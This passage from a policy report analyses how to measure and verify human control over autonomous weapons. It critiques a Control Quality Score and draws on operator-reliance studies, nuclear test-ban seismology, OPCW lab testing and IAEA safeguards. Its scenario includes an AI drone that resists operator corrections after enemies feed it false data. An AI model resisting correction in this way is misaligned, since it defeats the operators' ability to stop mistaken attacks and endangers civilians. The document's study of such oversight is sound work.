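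The implied target for corrections drops from 1.0 at the start of the mission to 0.6 at minute 28. Sahoo may have intended the target to depend on the size of the correction, since certification requires 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. But either target would have raised the component at the start to 1.0. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the score of 0.40 at minute 28 puts the drones at the bottom of the band for reversible actions, and 0.39 would confine them to holding position.

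Sahoo's formula does not specify whether testers should use the ratio of the least compliant drone or the average. The 0.4 is the ratio of the least compliant drone. If the two others that had treated the false target as real complied fully, the average for the three would be (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. The correction component would then no longer be the lowest, even with a target of 1.0, and the overall score would return to 0.58.

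Synchronisation freshness depends on the maximum gap between the operator's confirmations. The mission has checkpoints every 15 minutes. If the operator's only confirmations before minute 33 were at minutes 15 and 30, the printed values imply a maximum gap of about 53 minutes at minute 23, 65 at minute 28 and 30 at minute 33. Suppose a laboratory instead assumes that the maximum is the 15 minutes between checkpoints. At minute 23, eight minutes after the last confirmation, freshness is then 1 − 8/15 = 0.47. This becomes the overall score, instead of 0.64, and the drones lose permission for irreversible actions before the commander has issued any correction.

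The 15-minute maximum would be unworkable because even a perfectly controlled drone's score would fall below 0.2 twelve minutes after every checkpoint, and the drone would have to enter its safe state. For the score to stay above 0.8 until the next checkpoint, the maximum must be more than 75 minutes, because 1 − 15/75 = 0.8.

The belief component also depends on the maximum chosen. Sahoo's starting values imply a maximum gap of 1 between the agent's confidence and the operator's. A laboratory that considered a gap of 0.5 intolerable would divide by 0.5 instead and get much lower scores. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time, with everything else left as Sahoo printed it.

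| Choice | Score at minute 23 | Score at minute 28 |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Correction target of 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Maximum synchronisation gap of 15 minutes | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Maximum belief gap of 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.13 is based on the assumption that no extra checkpoint took place after minute 23, when the commander decided to hold checkpoints more often. In the table, the same drones at minute 28 could be either surveying the river with some restrictions or flying home.

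Sahoo defines interpretive alignment as an average from tests before deployment, yet its value falls from 0.95 to 0.91 and then rises to 0.92 during the mission. A laboratory would need to know whether to keep the original figure or recalculate it during the mission, and which orders to use if it recalculates.

A standard could fix every constant, perhaps with different values for different types of mission. It could also require laboratories to publish the measurements used to calculate each score, such as a correction ratio of 0.4 and a gap of eight minutes since the last confirmation. Governments that disagreed about the constants could still use these measurements to compare the drones.

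### Operators and the language of command

Any measure that includes a human decision also depends on the person who makes it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a weapons test, an over-reliant operator lets attacks on the wrong targets continue, while an under-reliant one calls off attacks that should go ahead.

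Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% probability of changing an answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers adjusted for country but did not report separate results for each, so the study does not show how much nationality matters.

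In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they failed to follow correct advice about as often as the public, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

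Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of over-reliance, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task before any advice, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and all attended one American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries.

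As with override rates, the result depends on which trials testers include in the denominator. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between respondents, their estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. If a standard required "the rate of over-reliance" without defining it, testers could report either pair of numbers.

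What testers tell the crew about a system can also affect the results. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they heard that its testing was unfinished. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same people if they introduced the same drone differently.

The cadets treated advice from AI and from human analysts almost alike, but Israeli military personnel did not. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information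 came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Americans and Israelis did different tasks, so the contrast between them is weak evidence about national character. It does suggest that a test procedure should standardize the display and the stakes of the decision as well as the choice of crew. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a civilian study, supports this. Experienced tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than online crowd workers did under several forms of display, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the display gave only the AI's reasoning.

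States could select test operators in two ways. They could draw them at random from the units that will use the weapon, which measures control as it would exist in service, including the effects of training. Or they could have one reference crew operate every system, which makes the systems easier to compare but reveals little about how well each army controls its own. Random selection suits a treaty about human control better, since a drone that only an expert can stop is a problem if conscripts will fly it. Its results would also vary more, so laboratories would need to publish each operator's results as well as the average.

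The language of command affects people as well as machines. Rathi and colleagues also showed bilingual speakers the opening words of an AI system's answers to difficult geography questions and had them choose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on confidently worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. A French crew and a Japanese crew might therefore react differently to the same warning, even if it is translated accurately.

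The agent may also respond differently to a translated order. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an association of government testing bodies, has studied this effect in civilian models. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two models with prompts in ten languages, for which members produced 6,000 new translations. Testing each crew in its own language would be more informative than testing every weapon in English, which would avoid translation but give a crew that fights in Korean a test unlike its work. Independent translators could translate the orders back into the original language to check that the meaning was preserved.

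### The number of trials

An agent that completely misreads 5 orders in 100 and understands the rest perfectly scores 1 − 5/100 = 0.95 for interpretive alignment, the same as Sahoo's drones at the start of their mission. An agent that misreads all 100 orders slightly, by 0.05 each, also scores 0.95. The second agent may be harmless, but the first may ignore one in twenty orders to cease fire. A standard therefore needs to define a serious failure, and laboratories need to report the number of such failures separately from the average.

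If serious failures are rare, it takes many trials to find them. Let R be the probability that a system gets through one trial without a serious failure. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n trials without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the reliability is at least 99% need enough trials that a system at or below 99% would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

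0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. The same calculation gives the number for other levels of reliability.

| Reliability to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

After one failure, testers can still demonstrate 99% reliability, but they need 473 trials in total. The standard has to specify in advance how many failures it allows for each number of trials. Otherwise a laboratory could keep testing after a failure and stop when the record looked best.

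Even good systems often fail such a test. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5% has half the permitted failure rate, but gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. If two competent laboratories each test this drone, there is about a one-in-three chance that one passes it and the other fails it. More trials, with a few permitted failures, would reduce such disagreements but take much longer. At ten minutes each, 2,995 trials take about 500 hours. Simulation is faster, but somebody has to show that the simulated drone fails in the same circumstances as the real one.

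### Why battlefield trials count for less

The calculation above does not apply to battlefield missions, even though armies that use a drone every day may soon have thousands of them on record, far more than any laboratory could stage. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent of each other and represent the conditions in which people will use the weapon, and neither is true of battlefield missions.

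Drones with the same software share its faults. If an enemy finds a radio signal that blocks the abort command, it will use the signal again, so failures will cluster. Hundreds of earlier successful aborts may show only that the enemy had not yet found the signal. Organisations also repeat their mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot air-defence system, in which three people died. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to both, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

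Repeated trials with the same people are not independent either. Each West Point cadet judged ten aircraft, and Kahn and colleagues allowed for this in their regression by grouping the errors by person. A common approximation shows how much information repetition can cost:

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar one operator's results are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than results from different operators) to 1 (identical). If ten operators each complete 30 trials without a failure and the correlation is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 300/3.9 = 77 independent ones. They support a reliability of roughly 96%, whereas 300 independent trials would support 99%. Recruiting 100 operators for three trials each would raise the effective number to 250.

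Battlefield missions are also unrepresentative because both sides influence the conditions. An enemy will look for the weather, terrain or jamming in which operators lose control, while commanders may keep a new weapon away from difficult places until they trust it. The records are incomplete, since a drone's log is lost when it crashes behind enemy lines. A software update can also make the whole record out of date.

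Laboratory scenarios have a related limitation, which is that a system's score on them may not predict its behaviour in other situations. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in tests of AI models. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance on the wider population of similar questions. A drone that obeys every abort order in 50 published scenarios has perfect benchmark accuracy. How well that score predicts its obedience in other scenarios depends on how the test's designers chose the 50 and whether the drone's developers had practised on them.

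One solution is to publish the rules for generating scenarios instead of the scenarios. The rules might specify ranges of wind speeds, levels of jamming and numbers of civilian vehicles, from which each laboratory would draw at random. They would also have to fix the skill and resources of the red team, because a better team produces lower scores. Sahoo asks national regulators to ensure that the red team's attacks are challenging enough, but regulators in different countries may set that level differently. No set of rules can generate conditions that its writers never considered. Battlefield records are most useful here, because testers can turn a strange failure in the field into a new scenario for the next round of tests.

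### Comparing laboratories

In measurement, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people test the same item by the same method, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories test the item by the same method, with their own staff and equipment. Feinberg (2025), in *Interlaboratory analysis*, describes these as the two extreme situations in which testers can repeat a measurement. A laboratory with excellent repeatability can still get different results from all the others, for example because its staff always score misunderstandings more harshly.

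To estimate both, an organiser sends the same system and written procedure to several laboratories, and each runs the test several times. The variation within laboratories gives one standard deviation, and the variation between their averages, after allowing for the scatter within each, gives another. The two combine as follows:

reproducibility standard deviation = √(within² + between²)

Suppose the standard deviation for CQS results is 0.03 within laboratories and 0.06 between them. The standard deviation for tests in different laboratories is then √(0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.067. If the errors are normally distributed, two results will differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time, which is 0.08 for two tests in the same laboratory and 0.19 for tests in different ones. Most of Sahoo's response levels are 0.2 wide, so two laboratories that followed the procedure could still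 differ by almost a whole level. A state whose drone scored 0.65 abroad and 0.80 at home would have no good evidence that either laboratory had cheated.

The usual guide to such studies is *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a multi-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part covers methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, including calculated values. The CQS is such a value, and so is the time a drone takes to break off an attack. The standard does not cover the outcome of a single trial in which the drone either obeys or does not, so failure counts would need other statistical methods. A later part explains how to calculate the limits within which repeated results should agree. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the 2019 revision of the second part added guidance on how many laboratories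 a study needs.

Laboratories that analyse samples for chemical weapons also take comparative tests, but they can divide one sample into identical portions. A drone's software is easy to copy, yet identical copies of a language-model agent may respond differently to the same order because such models often choose their words partly at random. Testers can reduce this variation by fixing the random settings, but they would then be testing only one of the ways the drone might behave in service. It is safer to keep the settings used in service and run more trials.

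Governments already compare methods for testing civilian AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes an exercise that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led with several other governments. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to improve shared methods for testing agents. A similar exercise on military control could begin with a harmless simulated drone that no army uses.

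The designers of such a drone could build in known faults. For example, they might make it carry out exactly 40% of each correction, misread one order in twenty, or turn right whenever an operator told it to turn left. If every laboratory gave the last version a perfect correction score, their results would agree but be wrong, and the organisers would know that the procedure was at fault.

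## How rival states have agreed on measurements before

Governments that distrusted each other have agreed on ways to measure nuclear explosions, analyse chemical-weapon samples and account for plutonium. The work took years, and accusations of cheating on nuclear tests continued for most of a decade because the correction to one formula was inadequate.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side intended to check the other's compliance mainly with seismometers outside the other's territory.

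Seismology had little influence on the test limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored all three limits. The 150-kiloton limit took effect only in March 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested prototypes at about two to seven times that yield.

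To estimate a yield, analysts start with the P wave, usually the first wave to reach a distant station. They calculate a magnitude from the wave's amplitude A, in nanometres, and the duration T of one cycle, in seconds:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

The term C corrects for the distance to the explosion. After averaging the results from many stations, analysts convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one formula for conditions like those at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and another for the American site in Nevada:

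Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A magnitude of 6.1 therefore corresponds to very different yields:

Semipalatinsk: log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.20, so Y ≈ 158 kilotons

Nevada: log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, so Y ≈ 491 kilotons

An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test would report a yield more than three times the 150-kiloton limit. With the right formula, the estimated yield of the same test would be so close to the limit that measurement error could explain the difference.

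The cause is geological. Hot and possibly partly molten rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic wave's energy, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's technical advisers. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size sends a stronger signal from there to distant stations. American seismologists had known about such differences since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

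### Half a correction

From 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet yields well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate a Soviet explosion.

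By the published formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of about 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, so the full correction is 0.40. An analyst who subtracts only 0.20 puts 5.88 into the Nevada formula and gets roughly 260 kilotons for a test exactly at the limit. The American government classified its own constants, so its estimates will have differed from this one.

Between 1981 and 1990, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit under the same methods. Gregory van der Vink directed that study, so it does not independently confirm his later article with Paine. Stronger support comes from statisticians at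 Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

Officials also misdescribed random error. Analysts at the time put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, and that the Soviet Union could use this uncertainty to cheat. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion has only about a 1-in-40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or less. It has the same chance of registering as 600 or more, and no government could explain away a reading that high.

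Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent methods. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

K^(1/√n)

Combining three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 and independent errors reduces the factor to 2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5. In Nevada, P waves alone had a factor of 1.45, and combining them with two other seismic measurements reduced it to 1.33.

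Averaging does not remove a systematic error, such as the one caused by geology, because the error shifts every measurement in the same direction. To remove it, the two sides need a calibration explosion whose yield they both know from another method. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that one side could exploit a large systematic error if the other did not recognise it. Tests of human control carry a similar danger. If a state's drones obey abort orders better on its own test range than anywhere else, and only that state knows this, every trial there will overstate how reliably the drones obey.

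Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides would have exchanged calibration data, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The US Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted the measurements. As a result, the two sides waited until June 1988 to exchange the data that could have settled those doubts.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

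In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to resolve a disagreement over how to measure the yields of nuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the resulting plan called for two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides measuring each yield on site.

The Reagan administration favoured an on-site method called CORRTEX for measuring a bomb's yield. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. But for yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

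CORRTEX measured the yield of the 1988 Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, put the yield at 140 kilotons. American officials said that the test complied with the treaty. They may well have been right, but they were now asking for the allowance for measurement error that they had refused the Soviet Union. The treaty's negotiators had partly foreseen this problem and allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

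In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). It replaced reliance on distant seismic stations with detailed rights to verify each other's tests.

| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site and check the data supplied about the test |
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave on site, use designated seismic stations, or both |

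Much of the protocol specifies how measurements must be made. It opens with 32 definitions, one of which gives the minimum size of a rock sample. It also describes standard layouts for the explosive and its container, because placing the explosive at one end of a long container can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. If a state wants to use another layout for a test above 50 kilotons, the other side can demand a reference test in a standard layout for comparison.

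The protocol also kept the inspectors in practice. If a state conducted fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could measure two of its largest tests that year. A standard for human control could include a similar right to a minimum number of trials each year, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

The new treaty regime came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test. The Americans had argued for years over rights that they therefore never used on a Soviet explosion.

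Van der Vink and Paine, both critics of the Reagan administration's policy, argue that the dispute was never mainly technical. CORRTEX requires advance notice and a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests. They say opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX for that reason, and they quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same in 1988. But the panel's half-correction began as caution among scientists before Reagan took office, and political motives do not explain everything that followed. Governments that dislike a limit on autonomous weapons could likewise attack the way human control is measured, which may be easier than defending a weapon that operators cannot stop.

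### Laboratories that take examinations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans such weapons. When its inspectors need outside analysis, they send samples to national laboratories, many of which belong to defence ministries. The OPCW therefore tests the laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it already knows.

The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) required each laboratory to identify the relevant chemicals within 15 days, using at least two analysis techniques, and to attach the supporting data. A correct identification earned one point and a missed chemical lost one. If a laboratory reported a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, it failed the whole test. Punishing a false report more severely than a missed chemical is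 sensible because the OPCW's findings can amount to accusing a government of using nerve gas.

In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the organisers added seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) graded 25 regular participants.

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than the laboratory missed | 3 |
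| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. The twelve laboratories that got an A included two each from China and Russia, and one each from Iran, Britain and the United States. A South Korean laboratory had prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the results. The participants discussed the preliminary evaluation with the organisers and had two weeks to comment on it.

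According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a designated laboratory needs outside accreditation and must normally take a test every calendar year. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it may take the next test. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, but four were temporarily suspended and could not receive real samples.

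For real samples, the OPCW adds protection against tampering and mistakes. Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two on site and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. At least two laboratories then analyse the material independently. The inspected state can have its own portion analysed if it disputes the result.

The OPCW also sends control samples, whose contents it knows, to check the laboratories' work. These caused a public quarrel after the 2018 poisoning in the English city of Salisbury. Four designated laboratories analysed samples, according to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018). RFE/RL reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and suggested that this pointed to Western arsenals. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory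 had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample, and that the substance had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury. According to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, two of the laboratories had reported the control chemical back to the OPCW. The control had worked as a test of the laboratories, but Lavrov used part of the results to support a different story, and the answer to him depended on trusting the OPCW's account of what it had put in the control.

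Testers of human control could borrow much of this. An organiser could record staged trials in which a drone responds to some abort orders but not others, then ask laboratories to identify the failures and attach their evidence. Inspectors could also copy the recording of a real trial and give one copy to the host and others to several laboratories, so that the laboratories judge identical material, as chemists do. Agreement among the laboratories would show that they interpret recordings consistently, but not that another crew would have produced the same recording.

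### Eight kilograms and one month

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. States declare how much material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check these declarations by measuring the material on site (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

No inspectorate can account for every gram, so the IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency's basic timeliness goals for detecting a diversion are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods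 broadly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components.

With these figures, inspectors can calculate how much work to do. Suppose a store has 200 identical containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. To divert a significant quantity, a state must empty four of them. If inspectors choose 87 containers at random and never overlook an empty one, the probability that they miss all four is

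(113/200) × (112/199) × (111/198) × (110/197) ≈ 0.0995

They therefore have just over a 90% chance of discovering the diversion. If the significant quantity were 4 kilograms, the state would need to empty only two containers, and inspectors would have to check 137 to have the same chance. The choice of quantity largely determines how much work an inspection takes.

That choice is partly a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could manage with much less than 8. The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure also allows for material lost in manufacture. The danger doesn't begin exactly at 8 kilograms or exactly one month after a diversion. States accept the figures because inspectors need a definite target, and because the same figures apply in every country under safeguards.

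### Whether the precedents carry over

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of an American government laboratory, doubt that AI can follow the nuclear example as it stands. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they write that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked identical from outside to the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts can independently validate such physical measurements against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI that would reveal harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers can examine the internal workings of a neural network, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that experts would universally accept.

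One possible reply is that nuclear verification also rested partly on convention. The 8-kilogram threshold is a convention, and experts had to agree on a formula before they could work out the yield from the height of a seismic wave. That formula needed a different constant for each site. If states could negotiate these, they might also negotiate the weight of an override score or the maximum time between an operator's confirmations.

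This reply answers only part of the objection. Negotiators can choose a limit of 75 or 150 kilotons, but the yield of a particular explosion is a physical fact. A calibration explosion helps because its yield can be measured independently by another method, such as radiochemical analysis of the debris, which is accurate to about 10%. Sahoo's Control Quality Score has no comparable true value. If one laboratory takes the lowest of six components and another takes a weighted average, no experiment can show which number is the real degree of human control over the drone.

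Some of the underlying measurements have true values. A drone either breaks off its attack or does not, and two independent clocks can time how long it takes. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a treaty limit on stopping time much better than it supports a limit on an overall control score.

Inspectors can conclude less from a stopping time, even a perfectly measured one, than from an explosion's yield. The seismometers recorded the explosion that the treaty limited, and IAEA inspectors measure the plutonium that a state might divert. A control trial only measures a rehearsal, and the real attack may take place a year later, with a tired crew and a jammed radio. Crews also know when inspectors are watching and may act differently. Nuclear testers could distort a reading too, by rearranging the bomb and its container, but the protocol could prescribe a standard layout. Prescribing a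 standard crew for control trials would not help, because the results would not show how a state's own soldiers perform.

Software makes the time limits much tighter. The IAEA can allow a month to detect missing plutonium because making a bomb from it also takes time. A state could replace a drone's control software in minutes, so monthly inspections could not establish that the tested version remains in service.

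Baker is more optimistic than Fujimoto and Benz about some AI agreements, because they could cover something physical. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count, and mechanisms built into the chips might report how developers used them. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame. But counting chips would not show whether a conscript can stop a drone, and a small program can run on hardware that no such agreement would cover.

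Baker's history gives some support for starting small. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The strongest systems have no known major failures, though a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the record. Weaker systems have failed, as when Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite visits from IAEA inspectors, who concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Trials of human control would have the same weakness if inspectors tested only the drones that a state chose to show them.

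## Setting the minimum score

A minimum score would let governments use measurements of human control to judge whether a state had kept its commitment, as the 150-kiloton limit did with measurements of explosions. Without one, two governments may agree that operators stop 88% of a drone's mistaken attacks and still disagree about whether an army may use the drone.

Governments could apply a minimum when they buy a weapon, during a mission or in a treaty. A buyer would reject a design that scored below it. During a mission, software would withdraw the weapon's permissions if the score dropped below the minimum. Under a treaty, the state that fielded the weapon would be in breach. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025 would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. States could have kept only the few they needed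 for training and countermeasures, and would eventually have had to destroy those. If a low control score triggered such a clause and the minimum were 0.80, a state whose weapon scored 0.79 could have to give up a whole class of weapons.

No international body has the authority to set this minimum. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. A binding numerical minimum would be a new legal standard, and Türkiye said in September that the GGE report's references to control "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript.

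### Sahoo's thresholds

The table shows in full the five response levels that Sahoo applied to the drones at the river crossing. Software outside the agent's planning would enforce their restrictions, so that the agent could not reason its way around them.

| CQS | Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more checkpoints and control probes |
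| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, and synchronise with the operator before each new sequence |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Hold position and protect itself; the operator must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Sahoo does not say whether the international minimum CQS for conventional operations should match any of these boundaries. That choice determines whether the state complied in the river-crossing mission, where the eight drones' score was below 0.8 for up to 22 minutes, below 0.6 for about five minutes, and never below 0.4. The score fell because an enemy fed the drones false data, so a treaty that applied its minimum during missions would let one party push another into a violation. That is a good reason to apply the minimum to trials before deployment instead.

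Sahoo's certification thresholds, 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones, apply at that stage. The 0.9 threshold makes sense for a change of course but is less suitable for an order to abort the mission, which Sahoo also counts as a large correction. A drone that obeys nine abort orders and ignores the tenth could average 0.9 and pass, so this threshold too needs a separate limit on serious failures.

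The drone that resisted correction at the river presumably passed certification too, yet it scored only 0.4 during the mission. In Sahoo's story, the review afterwards calls for stricter certification of that class of agent. But Sahoo writes that a system might score 0.95 in certification and fall to 0.4 after operating for hours on contaminated data. A higher minimum score would not exclude that system.

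Several other thresholds have no fixed figure. Each state's procurement agency sets the minimum for interpretive alignment and may adapt the correction thresholds to the type of operation. Commanders set the irreversibility allowance and the time between checkpoints. This flexibility may suit a single army, but it prevents comparison between armies. A drone that scores 0.85 for interpretive alignment would pass in a state with a minimum of 0.8 but fail in one with a minimum of 0.9. A foreign government told only that the drone is "certified" would not know which minimum it had met.

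Sahoo's norms for other domains do not include a minimum score. Agents that analyse intelligence would have to report their confidence, flag disagreements with the operator, track their sources and accept overrides. Cyber operations would need a robust safe state. The ban on agentic autonomy in nuclear decisions avoids the measurement problem but still needs a definition of agentic autonomy, because an agent that only summarises radar warnings for a president could influence a decision to launch.

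### A missile-defence gun and a drone over a town

Suppose a treaty required operators to stop at least 95% of the mistaken attacks that any autonomous weapon begins. A missile that appears 6 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second will hit it in 20 seconds, and the ship's gun must fire well before then. If the gun's operators could stop only 30% of its mistaken shots, the treaty would ban the gun. If negotiators lowered the minimum to 30% to keep the gun legal, a drone that hunts vehicles in a town could carry out 70% of its mistaken attacks and still pass.

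For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue against any single formula. They wrote the report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics that favours strict limits. In their view, human control has to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's mission, where it is used and what it can do. They distinguish five levels of control.

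| Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| A program selects a target and a person must approve | Against targets that planners have already located, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | In purely defensive weapons, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome |
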